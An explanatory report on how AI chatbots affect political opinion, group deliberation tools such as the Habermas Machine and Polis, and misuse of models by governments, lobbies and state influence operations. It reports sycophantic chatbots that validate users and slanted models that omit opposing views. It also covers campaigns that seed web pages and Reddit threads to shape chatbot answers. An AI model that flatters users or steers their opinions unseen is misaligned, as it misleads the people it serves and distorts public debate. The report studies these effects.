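The shifts were small compared with those in persuasion experiments, but 44% of participants said that talking to the chatbot had changed their views. People can therefore notice some of a chatbot's influence, at least after discussing a policy with it for ten minutes.

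The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, had very similar effects. This suggests that the political differences that audits find between companies' models may matter less in ordinary discussion than in a forced choice between candidates. All six could still share a slant. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could move people's opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, but by quite different means.

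### Agreeable chatbots

A chatbot not designed to influence opinion could still make people more extreme by agreeing with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that confirms a user's hunch about films, whether the hunch is that they are getting longer or shorter. The paper partly attributes this tendency to training on human feedback, so a developer could cause it while only trying to please users.

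Steve Rathje and colleagues tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political views in a preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about four political topics, which PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* lists as gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Chatbots that the researchers had instructed to validate users made them more extreme and more certain in their views, according to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*.

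How a chatbot is instructed matters to its influence on attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje's experiments. Their study compared a standard chatbot, one told to be more sycophantic, and no chatbot. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning.

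The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbots would polarise choices.

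The most likely explanation is that a flattering answer can still contain a point the user had missed. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot made people more accurate. Competition may not push developers toward ever more flattery, since people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But Particle.news reports that people in Rathje's experiments also enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less, so users may prefer the amount of agreement they already get.

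Few of the 30 decisions resemble a dispute over abortion, where party loyalty and moral conviction are stronger. Hewitt and colleagues, whose results are more relevant to such disputes, found no convergence. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed in the original deliberative polls but did not change after the chatbot conversations. Opinions became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than among people who had discussed travel.

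When researchers measured people's opinions after a single conversation with a chatbot, the parties stayed as far apart as before. This counts against Burn-Murdoch's claim that chatbots draw hardliners towards the centre, which was based only on comparing answers. Months of use might have a different effect.

A chatbot that disagrees may be better at changing minds but less pleasant to use. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or gave both sides. The opposing chatbot changed opinions the most, but people trusted it less. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate of how large such effects usually are.

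### Learning without changing sides

Ideally, a political chatbot would inform people without steering their opinions. To show that a chatbot does this, a study would have to measure both knowledge and opinion and find that only knowledge changed.

Two studies of political learning are partly relevant here. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps people use a voting advice application, a questionnaire that matches voters to parties. Participants typically rated it 5 out of 7 for improving their understanding of the political landscape. People who already liked AI reported learning more, so the ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured learning better, by testing people's knowledge before and after conversations about issues such as crime and unemployment in the United States and India. Its other main outcome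 was confidence, not opinion.

Neither study can therefore show that chatbots inform people without changing their opinions. The two effects may be hard to separate anyway, because a voter who learns that a minimum wage rise would eliminate fewer jobs than they had thought should probably support it more. A better test would compare the opinions of people who learn facts from a chatbot with those of people who learn the same facts from a balanced briefing.

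### Whether warnings help

In the *Science Advances* study, the researchers warned some people that the suggestions would be biased before they started writing, and told others afterwards. Neither approach worked, and *Scientific American* quotes Naaman as saying that "nothing helped".

A short warning did help protect people from AI persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a preprint from September 2026. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some first read a warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side.

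The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for added no clear benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so it seems to have made people wary of this particular conversation.

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued with people, almost always against their existing view. Someone who has read a warning can recognise an argument as an attempt at persuasion, discount it and answer back. Someone writing an essay isn't arguing with the AI, which only suggests how to finish their sentence. Rejecting the suggestions doesn't prevent their influence, since people who accepted none also shifted their opinions. Before giving their opinion, the writers had also produced an essay that may have leaned towards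 the AI's view.

Other explanations are possible. The autocomplete experiment that tested warnings divided 1,097 people between several conditions, so it might have missed a small benefit from them. In the persuasion experiments, people who had just read about manipulation may have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had swayed them. A fairer comparison would use the same warning, topics and model in both tasks.

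Slant in everyday AI use seems closer to the autocomplete task, because users don't see the AI as an opponent. If so, a general notice at the start of a chat may do little to counter it. Williams-Ceci suggests testing warnings that appear beside the biased suggestion. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI.

Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers instructed ChatGPT to correct people's economic misconceptions truthfully. Before the conversation, they told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and showed some of them a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. These warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it was arguing for the expert consensus. A good warning would make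 people more sceptical of slant without making them equally sceptical of accurate corrections.

### How a small shift could affect a majority

A shift of a few points on a 100-point scale can change which side has a majority. Suppose, for illustration, that support for a higher minimum wage follows a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, so half the public supports the rise. Now suppose that 20% of people use one chatbot, and that its slant moves each of them 3 points towards support, slightly more than the default history summaries did.

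The users' average becomes 53, a tenth of a standard deviation above the midpoint. If their opinions follow a bell curve, 54% of them are above 50, compared with 50% before. The extra 4% started just below the midpoint. Because only a fifth of the public uses the chatbot, overall support rises by a fifth of 4 percentage points, or 0.8 points.

Other assumptions would change the result:

| Change to one assumption | Rise in overall support (percentage points) |
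|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| 8% of people use the chatbot | 0.3 |
| Only 40% of the shift remains | 0.3 |
| 80% of the public already supports the rise | 0.5 |
| Opinions are half as spread out | 1.6 |
| Half the users have a chatbot with the opposite slant | 0 |

The 8% is Pew's estimate of how many adults were using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections, and fewer would ask about any one policy. The 40% comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured it a month after deliberate persuasion. Influence from a summary or a suggestion might fade faster or slower, and repeated use might renew it.

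How many people change sides also depends on how opinion is distributed. A 3-point shift would move few people across the midpoint on a polarised issue, where most sit far from it, but would move more on an obscure ballot measure, where many voters may be close to undecided.

If several companies' models slanted the same way, a larger share of people would be exposed to the slant, even if no company had a dominant product. Naaman argues that in a close election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A rise of 0.8 points could decide such an election, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would not detect it because the margin of error is about three points.

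## AI in group deliberation and the spread of shared opinions

Ten people can come to share an opinion about the minimum wage by hearing each other's reasons, facing objections from those who disagree, and settling on a position they can all accept. They can also come to share one if each of them asks the same chatbot, gets much the same answer and adopts its view, without knowing that the others have asked too. A poll could give identical results in both cases, even though a single model supplied all of the second group's reasons and its members never had to face each other's objections.

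### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine produces a *consensus statement*, a text meant to win the agreement of as many group members as possible. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

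A typical group had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion and the reasons for it, in about 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
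5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the favourite.
7. The machine writes new statements using the critiques, the opinions and the first favourite. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the old favourite and the new one.

Most reward models pool their raters' preferences, which can remove a minority's answer. This model makes a separate prediction for each member. The voting rule, the Schulze method, gives every member equal weight and compares candidates in pairs, so several near-identical candidates cannot split the vote.

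The participants never talk to each other, and even here, the arguments from other people that might change their minds reach them only through the model's statements.

### What the groups agreed on

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups as mediator, trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The comparison left out the critique round, so it covers only first drafts.

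Critiques improved the drafts. In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64–68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it simply because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which the machine did not use some groups' critiques. Participants ranked the resulting statements lower.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no change, so exposure to opposing views was not enough. However, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which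 suggests that mediation caused the convergence and that AI may only make mediation cheaper.

To measure minorities' influence, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes", then estimated how much the minority's opinions had shifted each statement's position. Minorities averaged 29% of a group. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people's own opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. A minority could therefore gain influence over the text and still lose members. The line also shows only which side a statement favours, so a statement could give the minority's position due weight but omit its best argument.

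In three weekly sessions, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions. Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The evidence for the minimum wage shift was marginal, and the assembly had no control group.

Groups that never met moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. They may all have been persuaded by good reasons, or the machine may have pushed them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved further towards "yes" when their group's statements favoured "yes" more than the members' opinions had, and found no clear link. This is some reassurance about stance, but the test would miss a slant in the choice of reasons. Because it relied on differences between groups, it also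 could not detect an influence that was equally strong in all of them.

### Designs that keep disagreement visible

Public bodies in Taiwan, Finland and elsewhere have used Polis, an open-source platform that collects votes on short statements rather than writing a compromise. Participants see the statements one at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups. It also identifies "group informed consensus", which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes as opinions likely to win approval both inside and outside any given group.

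The map can start a discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, brought divisive statements from Polis to live events, where moderators invited people from different opinion groups to explain their reasoning.

Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse* and found that Polis's developers and the organisers of each conversation still influence the map. The software can report only two to five groups, however many there are. vTaiwan's conversation about AI regulation produced five, so the software could not have shown a sixth. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements, and the platform's rules influenced which ones they saw. The software also builds each new grouping on the previous one, so nobody can reproduce the final groups from the votes alone.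 Gelauff advises organisers to reanalyse the votes themselves after a conversation closes.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that uses a language model to write several statements that represent a group proportionally. The model predicts how well any possible statement would represent each person, and writes new statements that suit particular subsets of people. The process then selects a slate of a fixed number of statements and assigns each person to one of them.

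The slate must satisfy a rule called *balanced justified representation*. If there are *n* people and *k* statements, each statement represents *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. The slate breaks the rule if a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all give the same possible statement a score of at least θ, but each of them is assigned a statement they score below θ. A large enough group with a common view therefore cannot be ignored entirely, though some of its members may still be assigned a statement they score below θ.

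Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They condensed the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements, then assigned each person in a new sample of 100 to one of them. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

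### A group split six, three and one

Suppose that six people in a group of ten want to raise the national minimum wage, three want states and cities to decide, and one wants to top up low pay through the tax system. A single consensus statement might be:

> People who work full time should earn enough to live on. Any policy should account for local prices and what small employers can afford.

All ten might endorse this. But a legislator could not tell from it whether to raise the minimum wage, and a reader might conclude that the group had no serious disagreement.

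A proportional slate of five statements would assign two people to each:

| Statement | Whom it represents |
|---|---|
| Raise the national minimum, because the lowest-paid workers have little bargaining power | Two of the six |
| Raise the national minimum, because pay has fallen behind prices | Two of the six |
| Raise the national minimum, because employers should not rely on taxpayers to support their staff | Two of the six |
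| Let states and cities decide, because rents and wages differ so much | Two of the three |
| Help low-paid workers in some way other than a higher national minimum | The third supporter of local decisions and the supporter of tax top-ups |

The slate shows where the group disagrees and roughly how many people are on each side. The group would still have to vote or bargain to settle the disagreement.

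The supporter of tax top-ups gets only a vague statement because the rule protects groups of at least two and she is alone. She would get her own statement if the slate had ten. If it had only one, the threshold would be all ten people, and the process would again look for something that nobody minds too much. Whoever sets the number of statements therefore decides how small a minority can be and still be entitled to one.

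*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, warns that a slate with one statement for each position can be highly misleading, because opinions take up equal space even when they are not equally common. If each of the three positions got one statement, a reader could not tell that one had six supporters and another had one.

### Where the designer has power

Designers first influence a deliberation by choosing the question. "Should the national minimum wage rise?" calls for a yes or no, so someone who favours tax top-ups for low earners has no obvious answer. "How should the government help low-paid workers?" would put that option on the same footing as the others. Tessler and colleagues had a language model draft 10,000 questions and kept about 5,500, partly to avoid provoking offensive comments, so their results may not hold for the most inflammatory subjects.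 In Polis, organisers write the opening statements and can reject statements that participants submit.

The aggregation rule can decide which statement wins. Suppose the Habermas Machine's candidates include the compromise above and a plain call to raise the national minimum. If all six supporters of a rise prefer the plain call, it beats the compromise by six to four. The Schulze method always picks the candidate that beats every other one head to head, if there is one, so the compromise can win only if at least two of the six prefer it. A rule that maximised the lowest individual score would probably choose the compromise even if none of the six preferred it.

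In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who helped design the machine, call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" and note that a designer could use it to amplify minorities. They prefer rankings to scores partly because people can distort scores by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

The designers chose endorsement as the machine's objective, and the essay warns that in large groups this could produce short, bland statements. For a group of 1,000, the designers suggest dividing people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two further rounds. People could inspect the statements at each stage. But if one person at every table favoured tax top-ups, the idea might drop out of all 100 statements in the first round, even though 100 people supported it.

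The model's own slant enters mainly through the candidates, because even a fair vote can only choose among the statements it is given. If the model has learned many arguments for a higher minimum wage and few against it, all 16 candidates may repeat the same ones. The original machine avoided only exact duplicates and had no special mechanism to make its candidates cover the group's range of opinion. The reward model can also mispredict people's preferences, and the essay notes that language models may be less accurate about those who write in non-standard English. It proposes showing participants their predicted votes so that they can correct any errors.

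### Whether agreement is the right aim

Some critics think that building a machine to find consensus reflects a misunderstanding of what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of them. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and aggregation rule already reflects a view of what deliberation should achieve. These critics think that even when everyone endorses a text, participants must be able to trace how the system used their words and contest the result. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

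Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that where people have unequal power and disagree deeply about morals, language models should not replace fair and transparent ways of deciding between competing interests. They would keep the models out of formal democratic decisions, but think the models could help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

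The designers reply that a consensus statement can report both where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay adds that the statements are proposals that people can reject, and that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint. Contributing privately may also free people from the social pressure of a meeting.

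This is a good answer about what the machine can write, but it is weaker on what training rewards. The machine learned from statements that people ranked and rated highly, so it will learn to record a split only if people prefer statements that do so to statements of vague agreement. The researchers also present the fall in division as a benefit. By the critics' standard, a group that ended as divided as before, but understood its disagreement better, could have deliberated well. Researchers could test this by asking participants to explain their opponents' reasons before and after the deliberation.

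### Less hostility without agreement

People can also come to dislike each other less without disagreeing any less. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant. Partisans don't expect a member of the other party to agree with them, or a member of their own to disagree.

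Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues used people who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party as the comparison group. An agreeing chatbot from the other party narrowed the gap in warmth by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt warmer towards their opponents. A disagreeing chatbot from their own party narrowed it by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. Both also made the parties seem closer together on the issue. Participants' own positions barely changed.

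Only one of these effects remained when the researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so perhaps few people would choose to have them.

A smaller perceived gap is not necessarily more accurate. The researchers assigned the chatbot's position without regard to what most members of its supposed party believe. An operator could do the same to make an unpopular policy appear to have support in both parties.

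### Delegates that deliberate for people

In the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) study a public website they built, also called HABERMOLT, where an AI agent can write users' opinions instead. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions on its own. In a discussion, it writes the user's opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may propose one. The Schulze method then uses the rankings to pick the winning statement. Users can correct anything the agent has written, but they may not know that it has joined a discussion.

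Low and colleagues checked whether agents conveyed their users' individual views by scoring how similar in meaning the opinions in each discussion were.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without consulting the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Submitted by an agent hosted outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

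In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's usual view of a topic was replacing what the agent knew about its user. This is plausible, but only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views. The distinctiveness score also doesn't show whether an opinion was faithful to the user's views, since users who really agreed would produce similar texts.

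Of 91 people whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, but many may never have looked at it. Correcting an agent's notes changes only its future opinions, so users have to find and fix earlier ones individually.

Low and colleagues then compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement from the same discussions, with two language models as judges. The platform's own method represented the agents' opinions best, but its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Simply asking a model to "be specific" produced statements that scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the agents less well overall. The group of ten faced the same choice between a statement everyone could accept and a policy some of them opposed.

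### Similar opinions without a discussion

HABERMOLT's agents show how a group's contributions can become more alike before anyone has deliberated. The same could happen when people prepare for a meeting by asking a chatbot. Suppose each of five people has a 70% chance of learning about tax top-ups from separate sources. The chance that none of them hears of the idea is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five instead rely on one chatbot that has a 70% chance of mentioning it and gives everyone the same answer, the chance that none of them hears of it is 30%. In practice a chatbot's answers vary, so the true figure would lie between the two. The group could still lose an option even though no individual was worse informed than before.

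Most experiments on AI and opinion are poorly suited to detecting whether AI makes people's opinions more alike, because they measure changes in the average. If opinions on a 100-point scale average 50, with a standard deviation of 30, and a chatbot moves everyone a tenth of the way towards 60, someone at 10 moves up to 15 and someone at 90 moves down to 87. The average rises by only one point, but the standard deviation falls to 27. A chatbot that instead moved everyone up by three points would change the average more but leave the standard deviation unchanged.

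The experiments that measured the spread of opinions had conflicting results. Conlon and Schwardmann found some convergence, mostly on choices outside party politics, while Hewitt and colleagues found none.

The similarity between different companies' models seems to depend on what people ask them to do. GPT and Grok rarely agreed in Convovo's forced votes, yet the six models in Hewitt and colleagues' study influenced opinion in much the same way. On HABERMOLT, opinions from externally hosted agents were as similar to one another as those from the platform's own agents, although Low and colleagues presume that the external agents used a wider range of models. A voter who consults a second chatbot may therefore get a different recommendation but many of the same arguments. The evidence for this is indirect, because models can shift opinion by the same amount with different arguments, and two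 texts can score as highly similar while taking opposite sides.

Researchers have followed some people for up to ten months, but only after brief exposure to AI, and most of the effects faded. Tessler and colleagues measured the fall in division immediately after the discussions. HABERMOLT cannot yet show whether its users' own opinions change. None of these studies tracked people through months of ordinary chatbot use to see whether their opinions, or the reasons they gave for them, became more alike. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning whole communities to use one chatbot, several different ones or none, then comparing the variety of arguments that people make. They would need to assign communities rather than individuals because people also pick up a chatbot's arguments from friends who use it.

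## How powerful actors use generated arguments

A government, company, campaign or lobby often decides on a policy for its own reasons, and then asks a model for arguments and evidence to support it, objections to rival proposals, or versions of its message in many different people's voices. The groups that used the Habermas Machine, by contrast, did not know in advance what they would agree on. A model's owner can also alter the model itself, as Musk did with Grok, but most organisations need only an ordinary account to generate this material.

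### The same model as advocate and critic

Suppose that a labour ministry has decided to freeze the minimum wage. Its economists' forecast is the one in the first minimum wage example: a rise would increase pay and reduce poverty, but cost about 300,000 jobs. An official gives a chatbot this forecast and asks for the strongest case for a freeze, including an answer to the unions. The chatbot might write:

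> A rise could destroy up to 700,000 jobs, and young people would probably lose theirs first. The unions speak for people who already have work, but a freeze protects those still looking for it.

A colleague gives the same chatbot the same forecast, but asks what would make the freeze a mistake and what the ministry has overlooked. The chatbot might write:

> The central estimate is 300,000 lost jobs, and the true figure could be close to zero. A freeze denies ten million workers a pay rise and leaves half a million people in poverty. If young workers are the main concern, a lower minimum for them might protect their jobs at less cost to everyone else.

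The critical memo could help the ministry make a better decision, but only if someone asks for it while the decision is still open.

The official asked for a defence of a freeze, so the answer leaves out alternatives such as a smaller rise or a separate rate for young people. The model itself left out the uncertainty, since it could have made the ministry's case and still given the central estimate. Every model in Anthropic's paired test likewise left opposing views out of most of its answers. A sycophantic model might also praise the plan to the colleague who wanted criticism, because the ministry seems to favour it.

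Even when a model conveys the complexity of an issue, its user can hide that complexity by publishing selectively. The ministry could release the first memo and keep the second. It could also ask an open question, "Should we freeze the minimum wage?", several times. If the chatbot favours a freeze in 30% of its answers, five attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of producing at least one that does. The ministry could then publish that answer with its neutral prompt, and readers could detect the selection only from a record of all five attempts.

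### Borrowed independence

A minister who says "the AI concluded that a freeze is best" makes the decision sound like the advice of a well-read, disinterested outsider, even though the minister's staff chose the question, the documents and the answer to publish. A second company's model may share the first one's slant, so its agreement would be less reassuring than a second economist's. An economist also has a reputation to lose, and a parliamentary committee can ask her what she left out.

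A lawsuit over grants from the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) revealed that officials had used a model this way. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, looked for grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to the ruling, quoted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, DOGE relied on abbreviated project descriptions and asked ChatGPT whether each project related "at all to DEI". An official then put the generated rationales into the spreadsheets that identified grants for termination. Because of the words "at all", even a slight connection to DEI could count, and a yes-or-no answer couldn't reflect a project's merits.

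The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants. PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that Judge Colleen McMahon later ruled the cancellations unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination and found that DOGE had no authority to make them. She called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, which implies that the officials who chose it are responsible.

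The case is unusually well documented because the plaintiffs obtained internal records. The court exhibits listed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) include the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers. They show what officials asked and what the model wrote, but not whether ChatGPT changed the outcome. DOGE was already looking for grants to cut and might have cancelled the same ones without it.

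### An official report with invented sources

In May 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published a report on chronic disease in children. CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations* notes that the report called itself a "clear, evidence-based foundation" for policy changes. Reporters at the news site NOTUS checked the report's references and found seven sources that did not appear to exist. Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) republished their findings. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, whom the report listed as first author of a study on teenage anxiety, told the NOTUS reporters that she hadn't written it.

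The report also misdescribed real research. It cited one review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine, but a statistician who worked on that review said the review had compared antidepressants only with each other and with a placebo.

There is strong evidence that someone used AI for the references in the White House's MAHA report, but only weak evidence that they used it for anything else. A Washington Post review, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, found that some links contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to citations. At least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. These findings don't show that a model wrote the text or suggested the conclusions. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether anyone had used AI.

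Within a day, the government had replaced all seven invented references, five of them with completely different ones. If a claim had rested on a study, the commission would have needed to reconsider it once the study turned out not to exist. The quick replacements suggest that the commission added some references to support conclusions it had already reached, although careless work under a deadline could also explain them. The reporters did not measure whether the false references influenced readers or policy.

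### Twenty thousand comments to a regulator

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have phased down gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. The board normally receives a handful of written comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 against these rules, all sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

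*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it. District staff were suspicious of the volume of comments and contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied: two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

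Three denials show that something went wrong, but not how often. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. People whose names had been misused may also have been more likely to reply. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in its database. If so, 20,000 messages would mean a response rate of about 4%, which real people could have produced.

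The role of AI is also uncertain, despite the article's headline. CiviClick offers software that helps write individual letters instead of identical form letters, but the company did not tell the newspaper how it had used AI in this campaign. Individual wording makes an organised campaign harder for an official to recognise, because 20,000 different letters appear to come from 20,000 people writing independently.

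Agency insiders thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the vote, which would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides. But nobody measured the effect, and the board was also under other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and Klink said that almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules. Environmental groups have asked California prosecutors to investigate, and CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general LA district attorney to investigate AI* (2026) reports similar allegations about CiviClick in disputes over gas infrastructure in North Carolina.

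### Fake institutions and fake authors

States use the same methods on foreign audiences. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts from Russia that were using ChatGPT to support a campaign to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the center's local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently unaware that they were working for a Russian operation. These employees made the campaign look independent.

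KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write updates for their superiors. In one update, they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After the Polish press covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

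OpenAI rated the campaign's impact as 5 on a six-point scale, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. The rating reflects public comments by politicians, and OpenAI reported no measurement of changes in people's opinions of Ukraine. The operators' own claims are unreliable because they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time depended more on generated text. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles, which put them in front of the outlets' existing readers. The operators also generated batches of political comments, but fake accounts had no such readership, and Business Today's *OpenAI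 bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI found little evidence of substantial engagement.

One user can pose as many people. Africtelegraph's *Anthropic démantèle une opération d'influence liée aux Émirats* describes a Claude account that someone used to run almost 300 social media profiles and a fake charity posing as a Swiss organisation. The aims included weakening the Muslim Brotherhood and influencing how the war in Sudan was portrayed. Anthropic attributed the operation, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

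### Pages written for chatbots

A campaign can also publish material for chatbots to find and repeat. Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic information about him. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd then added questions and answers about himself to his website. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Straits Times, reports that the chatbot's answer afterwards favoured him.

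Lloyd was following advice from CampSight, a tool made by a progressive group that recruits young candidates. The tool also recommended posting threads on Reddit so that chatbots would draw on them. According to Stocktonia, a local news site in California, CampSight can also ask chatbots questions while posing as different kinds of voters, such as a single mother or a retiree, so a campaign can see what answers each might get.

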